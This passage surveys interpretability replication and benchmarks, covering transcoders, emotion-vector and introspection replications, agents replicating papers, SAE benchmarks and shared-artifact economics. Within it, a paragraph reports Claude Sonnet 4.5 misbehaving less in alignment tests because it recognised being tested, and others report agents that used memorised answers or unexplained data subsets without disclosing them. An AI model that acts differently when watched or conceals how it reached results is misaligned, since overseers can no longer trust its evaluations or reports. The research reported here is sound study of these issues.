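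For the joint review, four teams also compared eleven types of transcoder. Their main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence that the graph traces back to the input and not to errors:

$$\text{replacement score} = \frac{\text{influence from input tokens}}{\text{influence from input tokens} + \text{influence from error nodes}}$$

They trained each type on GPT-2 with 100 million tokens and tested it on 260 selected prompts. They gave the cross-layer transcoders a quarter as many latents as the ordinary ones to keep the number of parameters roughly equal, because cross-layer transcoders need many more decoder matrices.

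Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher at a given sparsity, though not dramatically. Skip transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary ones, as in Gemma Scope 2, but on GPT-2 they generally had lower replacement scores. On Llama 3.2 1B they had a slight advantage over ordinary transcoders. Further training of one skip transcoder set brought the substitute model's predictions closer to GPT-2's but lowered its replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. Closer predictions therefore do not guarantee a better graph, and nor does a high replacement score, since a graph can trace nearly all the influence to the input and still divide the computation misleadingly.

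### Claims about Claude, tested on other models

The open versions replicated the method but could not verify Anthropic's claims about Haiku, such as that it plans ahead in some tasks, because that requires access to Haiku's activations. If Gemma has a Texas step, a similar step in Haiku is more plausible, but the lack of one in Gemma would not refute Anthropic's finding.

Outsiders have replicated a later Anthropic paper more often. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions as directions in its activations. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a write-up of a test on Llama 3.1 8B, notes that Anthropic did not publish the code. Everyone who wanted to test the claim had to write new code and choose another model.

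van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs*, extracted such directions from every layer of two models. They then checked whether the main way in which the directions differed matched valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. The correlation was 0.76 in Apertus 8B and 0.83 in Gemma 4 E4B, close to the 0.81 reported for Claude. These are the values for the best layer. In Gemma, valence was strong in the early layers and collapsed towards the later ones, so someone who had tested only a late layer might have reported a failed replication.

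*The Geometry of Yes* found a similar valence axis in Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering either model towards positive emotions made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extended the comparison to twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, half base models and half tuned to follow instructions.

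*I used this repo to partially replicate Anthropic's emotion*, a forum post about a library for such experiments, reports that a partial replication on Llama 3.3 70B gave results mostly similar to Sonnet's. The one clear exception was at the assistant's position in the conversation, where Llama's emotion activations correlated with the user's emotion at 0.63, compared with 0.11 in Sonnet. Unlike Sonnet, Llama seems not to keep the assistant's emotion separate from the user's, though a difference in the code or prompts could also explain the gap.

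Researchers could interpret such gaps more easily if they knew how much a mechanism varies between models that differ only by chance. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines this for one kind of attention head in Pythia models of four sizes, which EleutherAI trained from different random seeds. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot do the same for Claude.

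### A failed replication of introspection

Jack Lindsey published another study of Claude in 2026, testing whether it can notice changes to its own activations. He added a vector for a concept to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it noticed something, named the right concept, did so before its own words could give the concept away, and remained coherent. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials.

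An independent researcher tried the same test on Llama 3.1 405B, the closest open match in size that they could find. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials without an injection. The main experiment used two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps", and injected each at layer 84 of 126 with five strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers by Lindsey's four criteria.

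Llama wrote coherently at low strengths but did not mention the concept. At high strengths, it named the concept but wrote nonsense, such as "caps" repeated dozens of times. Claude could name the concept and write coherently at a range of strengths in between. The researcher tried smaller steps in strength and three other layers in Llama but found no such range.

Llama had 80 trials at each strength, counting both concepts together, which is enough to rule out bad luck if its ability matched Claude's. With a 20% success rate at even one of those strengths, the chance of seeing no successes there would have been $0.8^{80}$, or about 2 in 100 million, assuming independent trials. A much weaker ability could have gone unnoticed, since a 2% success rate would produce no successes in 80 trials about 20% of the time.

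The researcher lists several other possible explanations. They used compressed weights to fit the model on rented hardware, and the compression may have disturbed the activations. Their injection code may have differed from Anthropic's, and the two concepts may be difficult for Llama. They tentatively conclude that the ability depends on how Anthropic trains Claude after the initial text-prediction stage.

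The failure on Llama is evidence against the claim that all large chat models can introspect in this sense, though Lindsey had not made that claim. His paper left open whether the ability was general, specific to Anthropic's training, or limited to the most capable Claude models, and the Llama result is compatible with the last two. Lindsey does not appear to have replied publicly. The post also cites a study by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that large open models could detect that something was wrong without identifying the concept. Those responses would count as failures under Lindsey's criteria, so Llama may lack only the ability to identify the concept.

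The researcher published the code and the judged answers, so a critic with enough hardware could rerun the test with uncompressed weights.

### Replication by AI agents

Replications take time and bring little credit, so researchers may be tempted to leave them to AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code by itself. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced MechInterp-Replication, a set of instructions and checks for coding agents such as Claude Code. Zach Goldfine wrote it while learning interpretability through the ARENA course. A user names a paper and an open model, and the agent runs the experiments and submits a report to a shared repository. Small models can run on a laptop.

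Goldfine's first test was the emotion paper. His agent-assisted draft appeared less than three weeks after the original and covers six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues tabulate the results by model but draw no general conclusion. Goldfine called the draft an initial attempt and asked for comments. The announcement also links to a review of the draft, but Lin and colleagues listed comparison with human replications among the improvements they were still waiting for. The emotion studies described above are an indirect check at best, since they used their own code and mostly other models.

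There are good reasons to want a direct replication. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, that tried to work out what each component does in six published circuits. Its answers agreed fairly well with the published ones. But Claude, like GPT-5, could describe the indirect-object circuit from memory. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and usually avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader of its report would not have noticed that it already knew the circuit.

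To see whether the agent used its experimental results at all, the researchers mixed them with randomly shuffled ones:

$$\text{input} = (1 - \alpha)\,\text{real result} + \alpha\,\text{shuffled result}$$

Claude's accuracy dropped substantially when $\alpha$ rose above 0.7, so memory alone could not explain its performance. At lower values accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it had memorized the answer.

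Agreement with a published paper is also a poor standard if the paper is wrong. One paper described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia 160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that behaviour. The researchers then checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so the usual scoring would have penalised the agent for noticing the discrepancy.

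Agents face an easier test in fields where people have already checked the answers. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 social-science papers whose results human researchers had confirmed as reproducible. The three best agents' estimates had the same sign as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time. Without a list of confirmed results, success can depend on what the agent chooses to count. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, agents matched all 158 of their recorded targets in 12 runs on four papers, but the runs divided papers into targets differently and used different rules for accepting a match.

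### Checks across many studies

To estimate how often interpretability results replicate, researchers need to examine many studies in the same way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes searching citations, GitHub issues, Alignment Forum posts and authors' retrospectives, then classifying each claim as replicated, partly replicated, failed or without evidence. The last category keeps untested claims from being counted as failures.

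In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) ran the code of 30 interpretability projects using an agent they built, MechEvalAgent. The projects were ten replications by AI agents, ten open-ended studies by AI agents, and ten repositories by human researchers. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion that the results did not support.

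A project failed if it missed a single checklist item, so these figures do not mean that 90% of the findings were false. Missing packages or code that crashed could be enough to fail a project, though agents often fixed such errors a few steps later. To pass an item, a project also had to pass it in each of three separate MechEvalAgent runs. If the agent wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, and its errors were independent, requiring three passes would raise that rate to $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%.

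Some failures did affect the results. One agent replicated a circuit for predicting acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got a better result, 0.72, when it reran the analysis. The first agent had used only some of the examples without explaining why, and readers could not have learned from its report that the correlation depended on this choice.

Three human evaluators checked the same 30 projects, taking an average of 2.2 hours per project, and identified 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and 51 others that the humans had missed. It agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, but versions that could not run the code agreed only about 45% of the time, so reading the paper or even the code was a poor substitute for running the code. The three evaluators also co-wrote the study, and only one of them examined each project, so the study did not measure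 how often two evaluators would disagree.

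## Common tests and the errors they exposed

Checking studies one at a time takes hours per study and doesn't show which of two methods works better. A benchmark puts many methods through the same tests, on the same models and data. Benchmarks that included SAEs used to be hard to organise, because critics first had to train their own SAEs, and supporters could blame any bad score on that training. Google DeepMind largely removed this problem in August 2024 by releasing the Gemma Scope SAEs. Between January and April 2025, three groups published benchmarks that tested them.

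### Eight tests for sparse autoencoders

Developers had mostly judged new SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues explain in the SAEBench paper why this can mislead. An SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct everything perfectly with one latent active at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia 160M. All these SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in data can't explain differences in score. They tested these SAEs and others from Gemma Scope on eight measures.

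| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model's label for a latent predicts when the latent is active |
| Sparse probing | How well one latent, or a few, can identify a known concept |
| Absorption | How far other latents take over a latent's job |
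| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating a few latents removes a bias, such as gender, from a classifier of professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating the latents for one category leaves other categories intact |

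Absorption is a side effect of the sparsity penalty. Suppose an SAE has one latent for mammals and another for pigs. Both should be active on the word "pig", but training can avoid one of the two penalties by letting the pig latent write the mammal direction as well. The first latent then responds to every mammal except pigs. On each text, the score is

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of other latents}}{\text{contribution of other latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

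where a contribution is the amount that the latents add along the concept's direction. If the mammal latent supplies 1 unit on some text and other latents supply 3, the score is 0.75. Someone who used the mammal latent to search for texts about mammals would miss some of them, and its label would give no warning.

Matryoshka SAEs, a design that learns concepts at several levels of generality at once, reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. As the dictionary grew, absorption became clearly worse in every other design but hardly changed in Matryoshka SAEs. A developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected the design that separated concepts best. On the language model Pythia 160M, however, Matryoshka SAEs were no better than other designs at removing spurious correlations,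 perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographic groups only weakly.

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with few other kinds of method. A single SAE latent identified concepts much better than a single entry of the residual stream, which scored 0.65. On RAVEL, a method that learned its own directions from labelled examples reached 0.87, which the group treated as a ceiling. They acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several tasks, but kept those tasks because the results still help to compare SAEs with one another. SAEBench is therefore much more useful for choosing an SAE than for deciding whether to use one.

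Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin, whose work on SAELens and Neuronpedia had made SAEs easy to use, co-authored the benchmark with several contributors to Gemma Scope and others. Many of them had promoted the method they were testing.

### Sparse autoencoders against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with the methods people would otherwise use. It tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer drawn from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 passages that expressed it, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary ones. The SAEs were already trained, while most of the other methods learned from these 144 examples.

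The simplest of these methods, difference-in-means, averages the activations on each set of passages and subtracts:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ contains the activations on passages with the concept and $H^-$ those on passages without it. To detect the concept in a new activation $h$, the researcher computes $h \cdot w$. To steer the model, the researcher uses $w$ in place of a latent's direction.

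For detection, the score is the AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The test passages included near misses, which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

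$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A reply graded 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, and a zero on any of the three grades makes the whole score zero, so a method can't win by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
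| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

ReFT-r1 is the group's own method, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. Prompting steered best, although it required no access to the model's internals. SAEs steered better than linear probes but worse than the difference between two averages.

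Comparing the two SAE rows shows that much of the failure at detection came from poor matches between latents and labels. Each concept came from the label of a particular latent, yet that latent often detected the concept badly. When Wu and colleagues used the 144 examples to search the dictionary for a better latent, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, though counting words did about as well. The labels come from an automatic procedure that, as the group notes, tends to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. Choosing a better detector didn't improve steering at all, so inaccurate labels for what activates a latent can't fully explain the poor steering results.

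The comparison also put SAEs at a disadvantage on the smaller chat model. Gemma Scope had no SAEs for that model, so Wu and colleagues had to use ones that Google DeepMind had trained on the base model. The 9B chat model did have its own SAEs, and the ranking there was similar.

### Circuits and known variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the most general of the three benchmarks and covers any method that finds circuits or locates concepts. Its four main tasks are naming the indirect object, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small network trained to contain a known circuit. Anyone can submit a method to the public leaderboards, which score it on private test data to make tuning to the answers harder.

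To avoid the disputes over a single circuit's faithfulness, MIB scores a circuit-finding method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the connections, the distance from the full model is

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

A perfect method would score 0. On the indirect-object task in Qwen, random circuits scored 0.72. The best method overall, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, scored 0.02. On the harder science questions in Llama, random circuits scored 0.74 and the gradient-based method scored 0.22.

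In the network with the known circuit, patching each connection separately to measure its exact effect identified the true connections less well than random guessing, with an AUROC of 0.28 against 0.44. This was surprising because gradient estimates only approximate these exact measurements. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method did poorly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several together.

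The second half of MIB concerns causal variables, the intermediate quantities in a proposed explanation of how a model reaches its answer. Suppose someone claims that a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, and that certain features store the carry. The test runs the model on 30 + 47, where there is no carry, and copies the values of those features into its run on 17 + 25. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

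Mueller and colleagues ran this test with several kinds of feature. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions from examples of the variable. The other methods learn only which existing features to swap. These features are either single entries of the activation, which the paper calls neurons, or SAE latents from Gemma Scope or its Llama counterpart, Llama Scope. The last column gives the results of swapping the whole activation. Each figure is an average over layers.

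| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, Gemma | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the right answer, Llama | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| A city's continent, Gemma | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| A city's continent, Llama | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| The carried one, Gemma | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| The carried one, Llama | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

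SAE latents and neurons were chosen using the same labelled examples, so bad labels on Neuronpedia can't explain these results. For variables that someone has already defined, the latents were generally no better as building blocks than the raw entries they were supposed to improve on. Gemma's scores on carrying are at chance with every method. This may mean that the methods failed or that Gemma doesn't carry ones when it adds, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

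Other researchers soon built on MIB through a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop, where they tried to beat the benchmark's baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. Nonlinear methods substantially improved results for causal variables. The organisers could credit these gains to the methods because every entrant used the same models, data and scoring.

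### Random networks and random seeds

A high score on such tests is hard to interpret without a control, such as running the same procedure on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows that the usual interpretability measures for SAE latents fail this check.

A transformer with random weights still gives each token its own embedding, which the residual stream carries forward. An SAE trained on those activations can therefore have a latent that is active on the word "cat", and a language model can easily label it. A good interpretability score thus shows that a latent responds to something recognisable in the text, but not that the model learned the concept in training or that later layers use it. To support those claims, a researcher has to change the latent and measure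 the effect, and should repeat the analysis on a random network. The random-network control shows that these measures don't distinguish the two networks, though SAEs may still find different things in each.

A plain average across an SAE's latents can also hide meaningless latents that are often active. For example, an SAE might have 9,900 clear latents, each active on one token in 10,000, and 100 meaningless ones, each active on half of all tokens. Then 99% of its latents are interpretable, but a typical token activates about 50 meaningless latents and only one clear one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, therefore recommend also weighting each latent by how often it is active.

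Another control is to train the same SAE twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. They found that features depended on the seed in three language models, on two datasets and with several SAE designs. Older SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable than those with the TopK function, which allows a fixed number of active latents.

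The other 70% may still be meaningful. Suppose a layer has $N$ concepts, all equally easy to find, and each SAE picks up $M$ of them at random. Two SAEs will share a fraction $M/N$ of their latents. With $M = 131{,}072$, an overlap of 30% would correspond to about 437,000 concepts, and every latent in both SAEs could be genuine. The same overlap could also arise if the SAEs cut up the activations in arbitrary ways that happen to reconstruct them equally well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

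To test whether a claim holds for Gemma and not just for one SAE, researchers should therefore replicate it with an SAE trained from another seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible, so researchers still need to train a second SAE even if the first reconstructs well.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

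In March 2025, Smith and colleagues, from the team that had made Gemma Scope, published negative results from a project that tested whether SAEs could do something useful that simpler methods couldn't. The task was to recognise prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, even when a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's refusals) disguises the request.

They had expected probes trained on SAE latents to cope better with new kinds of prompt. An ordinary linear probe uses every entry of the activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that can use only a few interpretable latents should have less opportunity to do so. They trained probes at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request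 to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

The linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents fit them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded useful information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored only about 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on the new ones.

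The latents did help the team find a mistake in its own data. One of the latents that best separated harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected the data, which presumably improved the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs also find such accidental patterns. Two of Smith's co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on that paper. In the accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the group calls its results "substantially more negative" than those it had posted a few months earlier. SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines even in difficult conditions.

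Smith and colleagues considered their own result too weak to justify a change of direction by itself. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have helped. They gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority because failures had accumulated across several groups, including those reported in AxBench, and convincing successes were lacking. They speculated that the field had invested too much in this research. They also said that SAEs were still useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and that it was very hard to tell permanent flaws from fixable ones.

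Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* develops the team's argument further. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but could not tell how useful a given improvement was. It now recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of highly capable AI, then a "proxy task", a problem on today's models that lets them measure progress towards that goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only if those fail.

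Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's alignment tests largely because it had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

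The argument for testing methods on early tasks depends partly on how long one is willing to wait for results. Google DeepMind's team wants research to produce useful results within about ten years and doubts that work without intermediate milestones will do so. Someone more patient could object that early tasks may lead researchers to reject a method before it matures. The team accepts that more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models might succeed with time, and that proxy tasks can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that picks up only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception.

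The team nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. This was consistent with its position, since a tool can be worth supplying to others without being the best subject for further research. For its new chat SAEs, the team used the two-stage training that Smith and colleagues had recommended in their March findings.

### The case for keeping sparse autoencoders

Defenders of SAEs can argue that most of these comparisons tested them on the wrong task. AxBench, MIB and the harmful-prompt study all begin with a concept that already has a name and examples. An SAE needs neither, so its natural use is to suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues state this position in the title of their 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites.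 Google DeepMind largely agrees, and lists cases in which SAEs helped reveal a model's hidden goal or its planning ahead.

This defence is reasonable, but it makes SAEs harder to test. A fair test of discovery needs a rival method that also searches without being told what to find, and a way to count the discoveries that hold up. Kantamneni and colleagues' finding is only a partial answer, because a linear probe must be trained on a labelled dataset before anyone can read the texts that most activate it.

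Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, who all worked on MIB, dispute the result on steering itself in their 2025 paper *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features*. *CE-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for SAEs, cites the paper. Their view fits Goodfire's experience that some latents steer reliably while similar-looking ones do almost nothing. In AxBench, choosing the latents that best detected a concept did not help, so a useful selection rule would have to consider how a latent affects the output.

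*Steering LLMs?* (2026) goes further and reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It uses AxBench's ratings on two layers of Gemma 2 9B, but takes its labels from Stack Exchange forums. If the new labels account for the reversal, AxBench's ranking reflected the quality of Neuronpedia's labels more than that of the SAEs. The paper's repository contains every text the steered models generated, so supporters of the original ranking can regrade them. For now, the claim that SAEs always steer worse than simple methods looks too strong. There is still good evidence that they offer no general advantage for known concepts, since MIB and the probing studies also support that conclusion.

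### Data with known features

Nobody has a list of Gemma's true features, so every test described so far is indirect. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from known features. Chanin had also worked on SAEBench, but he and Garriga-Alonso argue that benchmarks on real language models are too noisy to show whether a design change is an improvement.

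In the simplest version of such data, the researcher chooses the directions $d_i$ and decides how strongly each is present in every example:

$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

An SAE receives only $x$ as input. The researcher can then check whether its latents match the directions and are active on the right examples. Suppose a feature is present in 100 examples, and the matching latent is active on 80 examples, 60 of which contain the feature. The latent's precision is 60/80 (75%) and its recall is 60/100 (60%). Researchers can't calculate either figure exactly for Gemma.

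Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made their data resemble language in three ways. Some features tend to occur together, some imply others as "pig" implies "mammal", and there are more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap. SAEs trained on this data had several problems also seen in SAEs for language models. Good reconstruction did not guarantee good latents, the latents made poor probes, and changing L0 traded precision against recall.

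The tests also exposed a new problem with Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits whatever the earlier choices left unexplained. These SAEs reconstructed the data better by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features. In two dimensions, for example, two latents that point in different directions can reconstruct any activation exactly, given suitable coefficients, even if neither matches a true feature. On a real language model, researchers could easily have mistaken the better reconstruction for progress.

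Synthetic data gives stronger evidence against a method than for it. If an SAE can't recover features from data that consists of sparse sums of directions, the SAE is clearly flawed. If it succeeds, researchers still don't know whether Gemma's activations have that structure. A model may store digits on a circle, for example, but the "true features" of this kind of data include no circle unless someone adds one. SynthSAEBench reproduced familiar problems, which makes its data more credible, but quite different data might produce the same problems.

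### Errors that spread through shared artifacts

Shared artifacts make studies easier to compare but less independent. Suppose four groups train their own SAEs, and each set independently has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. The chance that all four sets are flawed is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. If all four groups use the same set, the chance that they all rely on flawed SAEs is 10%, and agreement among their results doesn't protect against that flaw.

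Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 9B chat model were trained without any real replies. Any study that used them to judge what SAEs can do in conversations inherited this weakness, including AxBench. Smith and colleagues suspected that it explained their own disappointing results, and they could check because they had the original SAEs and could train more. Training on real conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe, so the release had made SAEs look worse than they were, but the probe still did better. Neuronpedia's labels, the source of AxBench's concepts, are another shared weakness. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to them.

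The makers or users disclosed these limitations. A programming error in a library would be harder to notice, because everyone using it would get the same wrong numbers. The NNsight bug in attention masks may have had this effect, but no published findings have been documented as wrong because of it. To check, someone would have to identify the papers that used the faulty versions and rerun their experiments with the corrected code.

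The negative results on SAEs come from more than Gemma Scope. MIB found much the same pattern with Llama Scope, and Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs for SAEBench. The studies overlap more in authorship than in the SAEs they used. Nanda co-wrote SAEBench and the studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, while Atticus Geiger and Jing Huang worked on both AxBench and MIB. Several of these researchers had helped to develop or promote SAEs, so shared authorship probably did not bias them towards a negative result.

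This history is arguably a success for shared artifacts. Within eight months of Gemma Scope's release, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had tested its SAEs against strong baselines without having to train their own. Critics could not easily object that the SAEs were bad, because Wu and colleagues had used the ones they considered the best available for Gemma. A company that had kept its SAEs private could have gone on reporting better reconstructions for much longer.

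But the same releases may have encouraged many people to adopt a weak method before anyone knew how it compared with simpler ones. They supplied ready-made SAEs, and developers supplied reconstruction and sparsity as measures of success, so newcomers could improve the scores without asking whether the improvement was useful to anyone. Smith and colleagues' remark about excessive investment supports this account, though they were speculating and did not count papers. The enthusiasm also began before Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind traces its own interest to *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper, and blames its slow progress on the choice of measure.

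Both accounts can be true, but the evidence for the correction is much stronger. The benchmarks name the SAEs they tested and report the scores, whereas nobody can observe how many researchers would have worked on SAEs without the public releases. More sharing would also not have removed one cause of the delay. Researchers could have compared the first public SAEs with difference-in-means, but having the files did not prompt them to do it. The method requires only a few dozen examples and a subtraction, and Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each example they generated.

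## Evidence from shared materials in other sciences

Download records can't show how much TransformerLens or Gemma Scope contributed to the growth of interpretability research. Counts of papers on the supported models can't show this either, because the developers presumably favoured models that people already wanted to study, and those models might have attracted many papers even without the tools.

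A randomized experiment would solve this problem, for example by training sparse autoencoders for a random half of new models and comparing the research that followed. No AI developer has done this. Economists who study science face the same problem, so they have looked for quasi-experiments, where access to some materials changed for reasons unrelated to the materials' scientific value. The best examples come from biology.

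### Cell lines in a public collection

A biologist who wants to build on an experiment often needs a sample of the cells it used. Biologists usually ask the laboratory that made the cells, which may refuse a rival or send the wrong ones. In the 1970s Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that HeLa, an unusually vigorous line of cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of other widely used lines, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Biological resource centres reduce these problems by testing materials, preserving them and sending them to any qualified scientist. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia.

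In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011), Furman and Stern asked whether moving a material to the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) leads to more research on it. Scientists tend to deposit their more important materials, so simply comparing papers with and without deposited materials would be misleading. Furman and Stern therefore studied three collections that moved to ATCC for reasons unrelated to the materials' importance. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering each gave up a tumour collection under financial pressure, and the third collection moved when the cancer researcher Adi Gazdar left the National Cancer Institute for a job in Texas. Other scientists could already obtain these materials informally, and no patents covered them.

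Furman and Stern used the collections to identify 108 papers that had first described a material. They matched each paper with another from the same journal and year, on the most closely related subject they could find, and counted citations to both.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a paper receives 10 citations a year before its material moves and 12 afterwards, while its match drops from 5 to 3. The first paper was already cited twice as often, perhaps because it was better, but that advantage cancels out:

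$$\frac{12/10}{3/5} = 2$$

On these numbers, the move doubled the paper's citations. Furman and Stern's main model does the same for all the papers at once. In simplified form, the expected number of citations to paper $i$ in year $t$ is

$$\exp(\gamma_i + \beta_t + \delta_a + \psi D_{it})$$

where $\gamma_i$ captures how much people cite that paper in general, $\beta_t$ the calendar year and $\delta_a$ the paper's age. $D_{it}$ is 1 once the material is available from ATCC and 0 before the move, and a separate term covers the three years around the transfer. The effect of the move is $e^\psi - 1$.

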